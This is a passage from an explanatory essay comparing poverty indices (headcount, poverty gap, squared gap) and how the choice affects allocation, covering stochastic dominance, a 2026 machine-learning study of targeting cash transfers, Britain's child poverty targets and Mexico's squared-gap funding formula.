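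The contradiction arises from the ranks. Within the east, the poorest person's shortfall has three times the weight of her neighbour's, so her gain of 2 outweighs the neighbour's loss of 3. The national ranking also includes two better-off poor people in the west, which changes the weights to 3.5 and 2.5. The poorest person's shortfall then has only 1.4 times the weight of her neighbour's, so the loss outweighs the gain. Thon's version has the same problem, because ranking among the poor and ranking among the whole population are identical when everybody is poor.

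A national ministry that judges regional offices by this index could reward every office and still miss its own target, or punish offices for changes that improved the national figure. Foster and Anthony Shorrocks showed in 1991 that the subgroup-consistent indices are essentially decomposable indices or rescaled versions of them. Avoiding the contradiction therefore means giving up weights that depend on other people's incomes.

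Sen thought this gave up too much. Part of his case for using ranks was that deprivation is relative, so a person's poverty depends on how she compares with others. He also objected that subgroup consistency applies to every way of dividing a population, including divisions that nobody has any reason to care about. Foster and his co-authors reply that the gap between what a person has and what she needs can also express relative deprivation, and the squared gap uses that gap as its weight.

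### Requirements that conflict

Some desirable properties of an index contradict each other, so no index can have them all. Atkinson cites a 1983 theorem in which Amitabh Kundu and Tony Smith proved that no index can satisfy the transfer principle along with two other requirements that seem reasonable: that the index rise when a poor person joins the population, and that it fall when a non-poor person does.

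The squared gap shows how the conflict arises. If a sixth person, also poor, joins the five-person example with an income of 9, the squared gap falls from 0.22 to 0.185 because her own squared gap is below the population's average. The headcount ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.83 because it counts her as fully poor. Sen replied that the two population requirements are very demanding, and most economists have kept the transfer principle.

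*A Class of Poverty Indices* (1987) reviews well-known indices and finds two requirements that none of them meets at the same time. It concludes that the choice of which requirement to give up depends on the nature of the poverty line. So a list of properties cannot settle the choice of index by itself. Someone must first decide whether crossing the line is an important event in a person's life or the line is just a convenient statistical cutoff.

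### When the choice of index stops mattering

People have disagreed about poverty lines for as long as statisticians have drawn them. Atkinson describes how Arthur Bowley, a pioneer of British poverty statistics, gave evidence for the employers at a 1920 inquiry into dockers' pay. Bowley had worked out a minimum diet. The union leader Ernest Bevin bought the food, brought a plate with a few scraps of bacon, fish and bread into court, and asked Bowley whether that was enough breakfast for a man who carried heavy bags of grain all day.

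Bowley called his own poverty line "arbitrary, but intelligible". Atkinson suggested checking whether disagreement over the line and the index affects the answer, rather than looking for a line and an index that everybody accepts. This method, which economists call stochastic dominance, has two main steps.

The first step is to calculate the headcount at every possible poverty line up to the highest that anybody would defend. If one outcome has no more people than another below any of these lines, and fewer below some, then it has less poverty whichever line is right. Atkinson proved that an index will also rank the two outcomes this way, or at worst rank them equal, if it is a sum of individual contributions, is continuous and never rises when a poor person gains income. The gap index, the squared gap and the Watts index all meet these conditions.

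Atkinson tried the method on American data, using lines from half to one and a half times the official poverty line. More people were poor in 1982 than in 1979 at every line in that range, so someone who thought the official line too high and someone who thought it too low would have had to agree that poverty had increased. The comparison between 1974 and 1979 was less clear. The share of people below the official line was the same in both years, but fewer people were poor in 1974 at lower lines and more were at higher lines.

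When headcounts at different poverty lines rank two outcomes differently, the second step is to compare total shortfalls at every line. If one outcome never has a larger total, every index that meets the conditions above and the transfer principle will rank it as no worse. This test settles every case the first does and more, because its rankings need not hold for the headcount or for anyone who thinks the harm of poverty jumps at the line. In the American case, the total shortfall was larger in 1979 than in 1974 at the official line and at a range of lines around it.

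Foster and Shorrocks, in *Poverty orderings and welfare dominance* (1988), connected these tests to ideas about welfare. If the headcount is lower at every possible poverty line, anyone who thinks more income is always better will judge welfare to be higher. If the gap index is lower at every line, anyone who also thinks an extra dollar matters more to a poorer person will judge welfare to be higher. A third test uses the squared gap and adds the idea behind transfer sensitivity, that this difference in how much a dollar matters is greatest among the poorest.

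The second test settles the ministry's choice in the five-person example. Lifting the two people nearest the line produces incomes of 2, 4, 10, 10 and 15, and helping the two poorest produces 5, 5, 7, 9 and 15. Which policy has the lower headcount depends on the line. At a line of 5, the first policy leaves two people poor and the second leaves none, but at a line of 8, the first leaves two and the second leaves three. The total shortfall is never larger under the second policy. At a line of 5 it is 0, compared with 4 under the first policy, and at a line of 8 it is 7, compared with 10. From a line of 10 upwards, the two shortfalls are equal.

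Helping the two poorest is therefore at least as good under the squared gap, the Watts index or an FGT index with α = 3, at any poverty line. Nobody needs to choose among these indices or defend 10 as the right line. The ministry needs only to accept that poverty is a matter of degree and that a unit of income does more good to a poorer person. The Sen index, which favours the other policy, is not a sum of separate contributions, and Atkinson's result does not cover it. The result does extend to Thon's version of the index.

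Dominance often cannot rank two policies. If one helps the very poorest a little and another helps the moderately poor a lot, the totals usually cross, and the ranking then depends on how much extra weight the poorest should have. A ministry comparing a few policies can use dominance to discard the clearly worse ones, then argue about the rest. An optimiser that searches thousands of options needs a number for each, so its designer must still choose an index.

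## What does a learning algorithm do when told to minimise poverty?

The ministry in the earlier examples knew everybody's income, but real governments have to decide whom to pay based on things they can see, such as the material of a family's roof. Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock, Paul Niehaus and colleagues turned this into a machine-learning problem in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026). Using household surveys from 34 countries, they trained algorithms to lower a chosen poverty index by handing out simulated cash, then changed the index and compared the results.

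Policies trained to lower the poverty headcount lowered it no more cheaply than policies trained on the poverty gap. This seems to have happened because the headcount was harder to learn from, which a better algorithm might fix, so the result may be only weak evidence against headcount targets.

### Paying people whose incomes nobody knows

Many governments use a proxy means test to decide which households to pay. Officials use a detailed survey of a few thousand households' consumption to fit a model that predicts consumption from traits that are easier to check, such as family size, schooling and whether the household owns a refrigerator. They then record those traits for every household in the country and pay a fixed sum to each one whose predicted consumption falls below a cutoff.

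A standard model minimises the squared error of its predictions, so a mistake about a rich household counts as much as an equally large mistake about a destitute one. Officials choose the size of the payment separately, and no part of this procedure minimises poverty. Sahoo and colleagues instead let the algorithm choose the payments directly, an approach Paul Glewwe proposed in 1992 using a small set of traits.

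Let Y be a household's consumption per person, X its observable traits and t(X) the transfer it receives. The algorithm looks for the rule t that will

minimise the average of L(Y + t(X)), subject to an average transfer of at most B and no negative transfers

The loss L is one person's contribution to the chosen index. Two households with the same traits must receive the same amount, even if their actual consumption differs.

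### Convex losses favour the poorer

Since the algorithm can't observe who is poor, it can only favour groups of people with particular traits. One group is poorer than another if, at every level of consumption, at least as large a share of its members falls below that level. Sahoo and colleagues call a policy "weakly equitable" if, whenever the budget grows, the group that is poorer after the existing transfers receives at least as much of the new money per person.

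Whether the best policy has this property depends on whether the loss is convex, meaning that each extra unit of income lowers the loss by no more than the previous unit did. The gap index and the squared gap have convex losses. The headcount doesn't, because its loss stays at 1 as a destitute person's income rises, then drops to 0 at the poverty line. FGT indices with α between 0 and 1 also have non-convex losses, as does the index of Fields and Bourguignon that adds a fixed loss for being poor.

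Sahoo and colleagues proved two main theorems about this:

- For any bounded, decreasing loss that is not convex (and whose total over all incomes is finite), there is some population in which the best policy is not weakly equitable.
- For any FGT index with α of 1 or more, the best policy is weakly equitable in every population, as long as the budget per person is smaller than the poverty line. The same holds for smooth, strictly convex losses that are decreasing and bounded below.

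The proof of the first theorem constructs such a population. If a loss isn't convex, there must be two income levels where an extra unit of income lowers the loss more at the higher level than at the lower one. The population consists of two groups of equal size, one with incomes tightly bunched around the lower level and the other around the higher level. If the budget is small enough, the best policy gives all of it to the richer group. The theorem shows that such populations exist, but not how common they are.

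The second theorem shows how uncertainty about incomes changes the earlier results about the gap index. When the ministry knew everyone's income, the gap fell by the same amount whichever poor person received the money. When incomes are uncertain, it matters which group receives the money, because an extra dollar reduces the gap by a dollar if the recipient is still below the poverty line and doesn't change it if she is already above. A group's welfare weight under the gap index is therefore proportional to the share of its members who are still poor.

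The algorithm therefore pays the group with the highest remaining poverty rate until its rate falls to that of the next group, then pays both. The resulting rule is

t(x) = z − q(x), or zero if that is negative

Here z is the poverty line and q(x) is the consumption level that a certain share of households with traits x fall below. The budget determines this share, which is the same for every group. Every group that receives money ends up with this share of its members in poverty, and no group ends up with more. Minimising the gap therefore also minimises the highest poverty rate in any group the algorithm can distinguish by traits.

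### An example with two groups

Suppose equal numbers of people live in villages and in a town, and the poverty line is 10. Incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in the villages and from 6 to 11 in the town, so everyone in the villages and 80% of people in the town are poor. The ministry knows where people live but not what they earn. It has 2.5 per person to spend, or 5 for each pair of one villager and one townsperson.

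To minimise the gap, the ministry starts with the villages, where no money is wasted. After it has given each villager 2, the poverty rate there is 80%, the same as in the town. From then on it must lower both rates together. This takes twice as much money per villager as per townsperson, because village incomes are spread over twice the range, so the ministry gives 2 of the remaining 3 to the villager and 1 to the townsperson.

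To minimise the headcount, the ministry spends money where each unit lifts the most people over the poverty line. Paying everyone in the town one unit lifts 20% of them out of poverty, while paying every villager one unit lifts only 10%. So each townsperson receives 4 units, which ends poverty in the town, and each villager gets the remaining 1.

| Aim | Each villager gets | Each townsperson gets | Village poverty rate | Town poverty rate | Overall headcount | Gap index |
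|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Minimise the gap | 4 | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.14 |
| Minimise the headcount | 1 | 4 | 90% | 0% | 45% | 0.20 |

The headcount policy does much better on its own measure, with 45% of people still poor instead of 60%, but it gives the richer group four times as much as the poorer one. Minimising the squared gap would favour the villagers even more than minimising the gap does, giving each of them about 4.7 and each townsperson 0.3. (The theorems assume that every group has at least a few members at each income below the line. Adding a handful of very poor townspeople would barely change these figures.)

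The protection for the worst-off group covers only groups that the algorithm can identify. Sahoo and colleagues withheld ethnicity, religion and caste from the algorithm because using them to set payments would raise ethical and political problems. So their theorem doesn't rule out one caste having a higher poverty rate than the country as a whole, even after the best gap-minimising transfers.

### A simulation in 34 countries

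The 34 countries are home to 76% of the world's extreme poor. Sahoo and colleagues mainly used the older international poverty line of $2.15 a day. The share of people below it ranged from 1% in Mexico to 84% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In each country, the algorithms learned from 60% of the surveyed households, using between 40 and 420 traits. They then set transfers for the other 40% based only on those households' traits, and the researchers used the households' recorded consumption to work out who would still be poor.

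The researchers wrote down their procedure in advance so that they couldn't keep adjusting it until the results looked good. The main exception was Malawi, whose data they used for practice.

They calculated the cost of lowering the poverty rate to 1% in every country. A 1% target for the whole sample would have cost no more, and probably less, but the cheapest way to meet it might have been to concentrate on countries where poverty was easy to reduce. They wanted some fairness between countries, so they added the requirement for each country to the objective by hand.

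| Policy that reaches a 1% poverty rate in every country | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Transfers based on perfect information | $52 billion |
| Gap-minimising transfers based on household traits | $211 billion |
| The same, with a single payment size in each country | about $293 billion |
| Gap-minimising transfers based only on where people live | about $306 billion |
| An equal payment to everyone, with the amount set by country | about $370 billion |
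| A universal income of $2.15 a day | about $1,100 billion |

The gap-minimising policy costs 4.0 times as much as transfers based on perfect information and 19% as much as a universal income at the poverty line. About three-quarters of the money does not reduce the poverty gap, because it goes to people who weren't poor or raises poor people's incomes beyond the line.

This ratio varies between countries from 1.3 to 14.7, and tends to be highest where poor people are few and hard to find. In some of the poorest countries, paying everyone the same amount costs little more than targeting. The ratio for the whole sample was higher in earlier versions of the study, at 5.4 with 19 countries in an October 2025 draft of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* and 5.5 with 23 countries in the 2025 working paper. It probably fell partly because the later sample includes more very poor countries,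 where less of the money is misdirected.

The last reductions in poverty are the most expensive. An algorithm can lower the poverty rate a little by paying households that are almost certainly poor. To reach every poor household, it would have to pay nearly everyone, because some poor families own the same things and live in the same places as families who aren't poor.

The simulation also compared direct training with the conventional proxy means test. When the researchers used the survey data to choose the best payment size, the conventional test did about as well as an algorithm trained to minimise the gap with one payment size, and better for the most ambitious targets. With payments typical of real programmes, about 20% of poor people's average consumption, the conventional test couldn't reduce poverty very far on any budget. For single-payment programmes, choosing the right amount evidently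 mattered more than changing how the algorithm picked recipients.

### Why training on the headcount didn't help

With complete knowledge of the population, the policy that minimises the headcount must lower it at least as cheaply as any other policy. In the simulations, however, policies trained on the poverty gap, with payments free to vary, lowered the headcount somewhat more cheaply than policies trained on the headcount itself.

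Sahoo and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the algorithm has to learn. To minimise the gap, it must estimate quantiles, such as the consumption level that a fifth of two-child families with a certain kind of roof fall below. Standard neural networks do this well, even with hundreds of traits. To minimise the headcount, the algorithm must estimate how many such families are at each distance below the line, because only families that cross the line count. This takes far more data, and the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of traits.

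The researchers had to devise a special algorithm to minimise the headcount, and they had to limit it to 20 traits. To check whether the missing traits explained its poor performance, they retrained the gap-minimising policies on the same 20. These policies performed almost as well as before and still lowered the headcount more cheaply than the headcount-minimising ones, so the main problem was estimation.

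The result is therefore a practical reason to prefer the poverty gap when data are limited, but it doesn't show that a headcount objective is harmless. With a better method or much larger surveys, a headcount objective could again lower the headcount more than a gap objective does, and again tend to pass over poorer groups.

There was a hint of this in Malawi, where about 70% of people are poor. In the October 2025 draft, training on the headcount worked better for a modest target of 40%, but the two methods worked equally well for a target of 10%. The researchers suggested that an ambitious target forces either policy to pay households far below the line, which leaves less room for the policies to differ. This is weak evidence, because Malawi was their practice dataset and the 2026 version reports no systematic benefit from headcount training in Togo.

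The draft also gives conditions under which the two objectives lead to the same policy. The income distribution must have the same shape in every group, only shifted up or down, and the number of people at each income must increase towards the line. Two groups with the same poverty rate then also have the same concentration of people at the line, so a small payment lifts the same share of each out of poverty. The villages and the town break the first condition because town incomes are more closely bunched. A headcount objective is riskiest when many people in a better-off group are just below the line and the algorithm can identify that group.

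### Who receives the money

Sahoo and colleagues look most closely at Togo, where their survey covered 6,171 households. The gap-minimising policy gives nothing to households whose traits reliably indicate that they are above the poverty line, and widely varying amounts to the others. If every recipient must get the same amount, the best payment is $1.59 a day. Some of the variable payments exceed $2, which the researchers think is unlikely to be optimal, since almost nobody in the data needs that much to escape poverty.

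The policy that minimises the poverty headcount gives each group between nothing and the full value of the poverty line. In every group that gets more than nothing but less than the full value, one more cent per person must lift the same share of the group over the line.

The study charts individual payments in Togo for the gap policies but not for the headcount ones, so it gives only indirect evidence of who loses out in practice. Across the 34 countries, policies trained on the headcount left a larger total shortfall than policies trained on the gap at the same cost. That would happen if the headcount policies passed over the poorest households, but poor estimation alone could also explain it.

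One objection to the gap index is that it gives no weight to gains above the line, even for someone only a cent over it. To test how much this matters, Sahoo and colleagues trained other policies to maximise the average logarithm of consumption, which counts everyone's gains but gives more weight to a given gain the poorer the recipient is. According to the paper's introduction, the gap policies raised this measure by only 1% less than these policies did. In the detailed results, however, the 1% is a difference in the final level of welfare. That would be a less impressive match, because most of that welfare existed before the transfers.

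The welfare-maximising policies made more large payments than the gap-minimising ones, including some above $2.15, which can never help to minimise the gap. The results were still similar because the households most likely to be poor are also those likely to benefit most from extra money. Sahoo and colleagues note that the policies would diverge strongly if the algorithm could identify people just above the poverty line, but the available traits didn't allow this.

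### What the simulation leaves out

The researchers assume that a transfer adds its full value to what a household could consume and doesn't change its other income. They chose traits that officials could plausibly verify and left out others, such as reported income and mobile phone ownership. But the surveyed families had no reason to hide assets like refrigerators from this algorithm, so the simulation can't show how well its rules would work once people learned which traits qualified them for a payment.

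The researchers also did not try the policies in a real programme. Their surveys date from between 2007 and 2024, and each simulation uses household traits and consumption recorded at the same time. Households often move across the poverty line from one year to the next, so a government that applied last year's rule would make more mistakes than the simulations show. Reaching a 1% poverty rate would also cost 16% of a country's GDP on average, which many of these governments could not raise by themselves.

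The surveys also tend to under-represent refugees and displaced people, especially those living in camps. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that their global programme would cost 0.28% of world GDP, and that paying every refugee and internally displaced person $2.15 a day would add at most 0.04 percentage points. Without these payments, the algorithm could reach its 1% target while many people in the camps remained poor.

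## Did national poverty programmes help different people when the measure changed?

Mexico is the clearest case of a poverty index being used to allocate money, because its law put the squared poverty gap into the formula that divided a federal fund between states. In Britain, poor children gained a great deal while the government had a headcount target, but the gains were not confined to children near the poverty line. Britain's more recent choices are closer to what a headcount would encourage, though cost and party politics could also explain them. The World Bank has adopted a distribution-sensitive index for its reports, but its main formula for allocating aid does not use it.

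### Britain's pledge and "poverty plus a pound"

In March 1999 Prime Minister Tony Blair promised to abolish child poverty within a generation. According to *Child Poverty in the UK since 1998-99* (Brewer, Browne and colleagues, 2010), the government then aimed to cut child poverty by a quarter by 2004–05, halve it by 2010–11 and eradicate it by 2020–21. A child counted as poor if their household's income, adjusted for family size, was below 60% of the median, which is the income of the household in the middle. This poverty line falls if the median does.

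For 2010–11 the government added two more measures, both headcounts like the first. One used a poverty line fixed in real terms, and the other combined low income with a lack of basic goods.

Child poverty fell from 26.1% in 1998–99 to 21.3% in 2004–05, narrowly missing the first target, and then rose for three years. By 2010–11 it had fallen to 18%, but 600,000 more children were poor than the second target allowed.

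By then critics had a slogan for their complaint. *Redefining poverty?* recounts that Nick Clegg, the deputy prime minister, wrote in November 2010 that "poverty plus a pound is not enough". Iain Duncan Smith, in *The Abbey Centre*, a speech he gave as work and pensions secretary in June 2012, said that giving a pound to a family a pound below the poverty line might hit a target while people "stuck at the very bottom" stayed there. He also argued that benefit payments do little for a family unless something else in its life changes. Only the first complaint is about the index, because the second concerns where the income comes from and would apply equally to a squared-gap target.

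Brewer and colleagues at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute, had already tested the first complaint. If ministers had aimed at families just below the poverty line, poverty would have fallen at 60% of median income and at hardly any other line. They compared child poverty in 1998–99 and 2008–09 at every possible line up to the median, and found that it had fallen at every line from 43% upwards. The fall was about the same size at any line between 55% and 75%, and largest at 65%, not at the 60% target. Incomes had grown fastest for children between about the 10th and 40th percentiles, a wide band on both sides of the line.

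In 1998–99 an unusually large number of children had household incomes just below the government's poverty line, so a general rise in poor families' incomes lifted many of them above it. That luck made the early progress easier, but it doesn't mean anyone targeted those families.

The test can't show what became of the children who were poor in 1998–99, because the survey interviews different families each year. Brewer and colleagues credit tax and benefit reforms with much of the fall in child poverty, but part of it came from more lone parents finding work.

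### The very poorest, and the people nobody counted

The charge might still hold below 43% of the median. Brewer, Phillips and Sibieta (2010) report in *Living Standards, Inequality and Poverty* that between 1996–97 and 2007–08, the share of the whole population below 60% of the median fell by about one percentage point, while the share below 40% rose by 1.7 points. We would expect this pattern if the government had helped people near the line and neglected the poorest.

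However, very low recorded incomes are a poor guide to how people live. Up to 2000–01, the rise came largely from households with recorded incomes below 20% of the median, including zero. Families with children in that group reported less deprivation than such incomes would suggest. Deductions from income, such as student loan contributions, also accounted for some of the rise, and some of these deductions were unrealistically large.

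The increase after 2004–05 looks more genuine. It came mainly from people with incomes between 20% and 40% of the median, whose living standards are very low on average. But the headline poverty rate was also rising in those years, so the poorest were not falling behind while people near the poverty line gained. The evidence therefore goes against "poverty plus a pound" for most poor children but leaves the question open for the very poorest. A squared-gap target would not have avoided this difficulty, because it gives the most weight to the incomes the survey measures worst.

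The choice of whom to count may have mattered more than the choice of poverty line. Between 1996–97 and 2007–08, poverty fell from 26.7% to 22.5% among children and rose from 12.0% to 14.0% among working-age adults without children, whom the pledge did not cover. Labour's tax and benefit changes favoured families with children and did little for those adults. But the changes also favoured pensioners, whom the pledge did not cover either, and their poverty fell too. A government that cared about children might have spent the money on them even without a target.

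### Two ways to spend money on poor children

A later government dropped the targets in 2015, but Labour used the same measure again when it returned to power in 2024 and began work on a new child poverty strategy. Two benefit rules received most of the attention.

Universal credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, includes about £3,500 a year for each child. The two-child limit withheld that sum for most third and later children born after 5 April 2017. A separate rule, the household benefit cap, limits a family's total benefits to £22,020 a year outside London and £25,323 in London. Families are exempt from the cap if they receive disability benefits or earn more than a modest amount.

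In 2024 the IFS simulated the effects of ending either rule, along with other reforms. It used a main poverty line of 60% of 2010–11 median income, adjusted for inflation, and a 40% line for deep poverty. The estimates are for the long run, when the two-child limit would have applied to every large family.

| Reform | Cost per year | Children lifted over the main line | Cost per child | Children lifted over the lower line | Cost per child |
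|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the two-child limit | £2,450m | 540,000 | £4,510 | 110,000 | £22,050 |
| End the benefit cap | £480m | 10,000 | £46,560 | 30,000 | £13,850 |
| End both | £3,340m | 620,000 | £5,400 | 210,000 | £15,770 |
| Free school meals for all children in families on universal credit | £1,110m | 110,000 | £10,210 | 10,000 | £76,590 |
| More housing support for private renters | £450m | 40,000 | £11,040 | 10,000 | £59,340 |

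Ending the limit is about ten times better value than ending the cap when poverty is measured at the main line, but ending the cap is better value at the lower line. Families who hit the cap are so far below the main line that an extra £4,730 a year would leave most of them under it, even though it would raise their incomes by a third on average. Ending the limit would raise affected families' incomes by 13%, but many of them are close enough to the main line for that to lift them above it.

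In both cases about 60% of the money would go to households with children in poverty. The IFS didn't calculate a poverty gap, but that figure suggests the two reforms would reduce it by about the same amount per pound. Ending the cap would probably reduce the squared gap more, because its recipients are poorer.

Housing support is the reform in the table that most resembles "poverty plus a pound". It would give affected families with children only £480 a year on average, but the IFS says it would lower the headline rate because many children are just below the line. Compared with ending the cap, it costs about a quarter as much for each child lifted over the main line, but about four times as much for each child lifted over the lower one.

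The figure of almost £47,000 per child for the cap can mislead, because it assumes that the two-child limit stays. The limit kept many large families' benefits below the cap, and ending it raises some of them enough for the cap to apply. The IFS gives the example of an out-of-work lone parent with three young children who has £16,175 a year after rent, against a poverty line of £19,756. If the government ended the limit and restored a small family payment, her benefits would rise by £4,000, but the cap would then cut them by £2,713. Ending only the cap would give her nothing, since her benefits are already below it. Ending both rules and restoring the payment would lift her family out of poverty.

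So the value of ending the cap depends on whether the limit is still in place. Comparing the first and third rows of the table shows that ending the cap after the limit has gone costs another £890 million a year. It lifts a further 80,000 children over the main line, at about £11,000 each, and a further 100,000 over the lower line, at about £9,000 each. These costs per child are approximate because they use rounded figures, but £11,000 is far less than £47,000.

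### What the government did

Ministers ended the two-child limit on 6 April 2026 but kept the benefit cap. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed in September that the cap's levels had not changed. According to DWP's *Benefit cap* (2026), the cap reduced the benefits of 160,000 households in May 2026. The number of capped households on universal credit had risen by 48% since February, and their average loss had grown from £237 to £346 a month. Benefit rates also went up in April, so the end of the two-child limit was not the only cause.

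Some families subject to the limit therefore gained nothing when it ended. DWP's *Universal Credit claimants statistics on the two child limit policy, April 2026* (2026) counts 478,120 households that were not receiving money for at least one child because of the limit. DWP expected 436,780 of them to receive more and 41,340 to receive no increase. The benefit cap was the reason 35,530 of those 41,340 households, with 129,160 children, would receive no increase. Most of the others already received a temporary top-up that would shrink as their new entitlement grew.

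These figures are forecasts based on the families' circumstances in April, and they exclude families who gained something before reaching the cap. The department's earlier impact assessment estimated that 50,000 families would gain nothing and another 20,000 would gain only in part, according to The Independent's *50,000 families to gain nothing after two child benefit cap*.

Those who did gain often gained a lot. IFS's *April's universal credit changes mean giveaways now, takeaways later* (2026) puts the average immediate gain at £4,100 a year for around 480,000 families. That April, the government also halved the extra payment for most new claimants who are too ill to work, a cut that will take decades to have its full effect. A child poverty rate reflects that loss only when the cut pushes a household with children below the poverty line.

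### A second headline metric

The UK government's strategy, published in December 2025, has two headline metrics. The first is the share of children in households below 60% of median income after housing costs. The second, deep material poverty, is based on what families can afford, regardless of their income. The government's *Our Children, Our Future* (2026) explains that this metric uses 13 items that the public considers most essential, covering needs such as food, heating and housing. A child is in deep material poverty if the family goes without four or more of them for lack of money.

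In 2024–25, 4.0 million children (27%) were poor by the first metric and 1.9 million (13%) by the second. The new metric avoids some of the problems with very low recorded incomes, because a self-employed parent who reports a loss but can heat the house and feed the children is not counted as poor.

The measure is still a headcount, with a threshold of four missing essentials. A family's children leave the count if it goes from lacking four essentials to lacking three, but not if it goes from nine to five. This creates the same incentive as an income line. The measure draws attention to more severe hardship but gives no extra weight to the most severe cases.

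The government can simulate how a reform would affect incomes, and it projects that the income metric will fall to 25% by 2029–30. It says it cannot project deep material poverty in the same way, because the result depends on things such as savings and help from relatives. A minister choosing between two reforms can therefore see an estimate of how many children each would lift over the income line, but no comparable estimate for deep material poverty. This is likely to give the income line more influence on the choice, even if the strategy gives both metrics equal status.

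### How much did the metric decide?

There is good evidence that the headcount was part of the argument for ending the two-child limit. DWP's *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the change as part of a package meant to reduce the number of children in relative poverty by the end of the Parliament. In the UK government press release *Two-child limit scrapped as historic Bill to lift 450,000 children*, ministers called it the most cost-effective way available to them to reduce poverty rates.

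Ministers had access to IFS evidence about the depth of poverty as well as the headcount. In *Child-poverty research informs major policy change*, an article by UKRI, the public body that funds much British research, Tom Waters of the IFS says he sat on an advisory group for the government's child poverty taskforce. He also says that ending the limit does less for children in deep poverty, because of the cap.

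But the metric can't explain when the government changed its mind. The IFS ranked ending the limit first in 2024, while the government was still defending the limit. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Bill*, Ashley Fox, an opposition MP, pointed out that Labour had earlier suspended some of its own MPs for voting against the limit. Neither the poverty line nor the ranking had changed when the government reversed its position. Pressure within the party and the state of the budget are more likely reasons.

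A different metric might not have changed the decision on the limit either. Ending the limit lifts 110,000 children out of deep poverty, more than ending the cap alone does, because it is a much bigger reform. A government that cared only about deep poverty could reasonably have ended the limit first, and would then have had a strong reason to end the cap as well.

The metric is therefore more likely to have influenced the decision to keep the cap. The government's other large measure was to extend free school meals to all children in families on universal credit from September 2026. The IFS estimates that the meals cost about £10,000 for each child lifted over the main poverty line, close to my estimate of £11,000 for ending the cap once the limit has gone. For each child lifted out of deep poverty, the meals cost more than eight times as much as ending the cap. The two reforms are therefore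 similar value when judged by the headcount alone, but ending the cap is much better value when judged by depth.

That fits a government guided by the headcount, but also other explanations. Free meals reach children directly, and extending them may reduce stigma. Supporters of the cap believe it encourages people to work. DWP research suggests it has moved a small number into jobs, though most affected families changed neither their work nor their home. A minister who thinks benefits should be capped would keep a cap under any poverty index.

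Parliament also spent little time on the question. MPs proposed a clause that would have required ministers to report on how the Act affected children in capped households, but the clause was not called, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Act 2026* (2026).

A headcount target evidently does not stop a government from helping people far below the poverty line if it wants to. The Scottish government has kept a target for the child poverty rate, yet since 2023 it has used discretionary housing payments to make up for the benefit cap. That is one of the worst ways to spend money on child poverty in the IFS's ranking by headcount.

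The British evidence is a weak test of cause and effect. The government states in its evaluation plan that there is no counterfactual, meaning no comparison group to show what would have happened without the strategy. We also cannot observe what the same ministers would have chosen under a squared-gap target. Research on schools gives better evidence about thresholds because researchers can compare pupils on either side of a pass mark. At most, the British record supports the claim that the headcount made one popular reform easier to justify and another easier to leave out.

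### Mexico's squared gap

Mexico put its index into law. From 1998, the Fiscal Coordination Law told the federal government how to divide a fund for local public works, such as drains and water pipes, between the states. The calculation had four steps:

1. Officials measured how far each household fell short of a minimum in income, schooling, living space, drainage, and electricity or cooking fuel.
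2. They combined the five shortfalls into one score, with 46% of the weight on income. Households in extreme poverty had scores between 0 and 1, and officials left the others out.
3. They squared each score and multiplied it by the number of people in the household.
4. They added up the results for each state and gave the state the same share of the fund as it had of the national total.

In symbols, with s for a household's score and m for its number of members:

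state's share = (sum of m × s² in the state) / (sum of m × s² in the country)

This measure is a squared gap covering several needs at once. It uses totals instead of averages, so if two states have the same poverty rate, the one with more poor people receives more money.

Suppose one state has 100 people in extreme poverty, each with a score of 0.2, and another has 50, each with a score of 0.6. Each state's share of the fund depends on the power to which the formula raises the scores.

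| Basis for sharing the fund | State with 100 less deeply poor people | State with 50 more deeply poor people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of poor people | 67% | 33% |
| Total of their scores | 40% | 60% |
| Total of their squared scores | 18% | 82% |

So the index certainly affected how much each state received, which we can't say of the British headcount. But we can't tell from the formula how much of the benefit reached the poorest households, because states divided their money between municipalities using the same formula or a simpler one, and mayors then chose the projects. A municipality could receive money because its remote hamlets were poor and spend it on drains in the main town.

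In the early 1990s, before the formula, much of Mexico's anti-poverty spending went through PRONASOL, a programme over which the president had wide discretion. Alberto Díaz-Cayeros, Federico Estévez and Beatriz Magaloni argue in *The Political Logic of Poverty Relief* (2016) that electoral calculation shaped where PRONASOL's money went. Any fixed formula, including one based on a headcount, would have limited that influence. Comparing spending before and after 1998 would therefore mix the effect of having a formula with the effect of squaring the scores.

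A 2013 reform allows a cleaner comparison. The new formula no longer squares anything. It distributes money mainly according to the number of people in extreme poverty multiplied by the average number of basic things they lack, and it reserves a fifth of the money it governs for states that reduce extreme poverty. But it applies only to growth in the fund above its 2013 level, so the old formula's influence on the states' shares fades slowly. Comparing the two formulas on the same data would show which states gain from the squaring, but identifying which families gain would require records of who uses each project.

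### PROGRESA

Mexico's PROGRESA cash programme, launched in 1997, was aimed at the poorest rural families, but its rules for selecting and paying them did not use the squared poverty gap.

Officials first ranked villages by a deprivation index, using census data such as literacy, dirt floors and running water. They chose highly deprived villages that had a school and a clinic within reach. They then surveyed every household in those villages and used a form of proxy means test to classify each as poor or not poor. Finally, villagers could challenge the list at a meeting.

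A family that qualified received a fixed food grant, plus a grant for each child in school from the third year of primary to the third year of secondary. The school grants rose with each year of schooling and were larger for girls at secondary level, and the programme capped the total per family. None of these amounts depended on how poor the family was. A destitute couple whose children had grown up received only the food grant, while a family just inside the cutoff with three children at school received several times as much.

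Changing the selection rule changed who received help. The first version classified about half of the households in the evaluation villages as poor. Officials worried that it missed poor older people who no longer lived with their children, and they revised it before most payments began. The revised version admitted nearly 80% of households. However, the revision changed how the programme identified poor households, not the weights in an index.

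In *Targeting the Poor in Mexico* (2001), Emmanuel Skoufias, Benjamin Davis and Sergio de la Vega compared the families that PROGRESA selected with those that a measure of household consumption would have selected. The programme was good at finding the poorest villages and households but less good at separating moderately poor households from those slightly better off. Confusing these two groups matters fairly little under the squared gap but more under a headcount.

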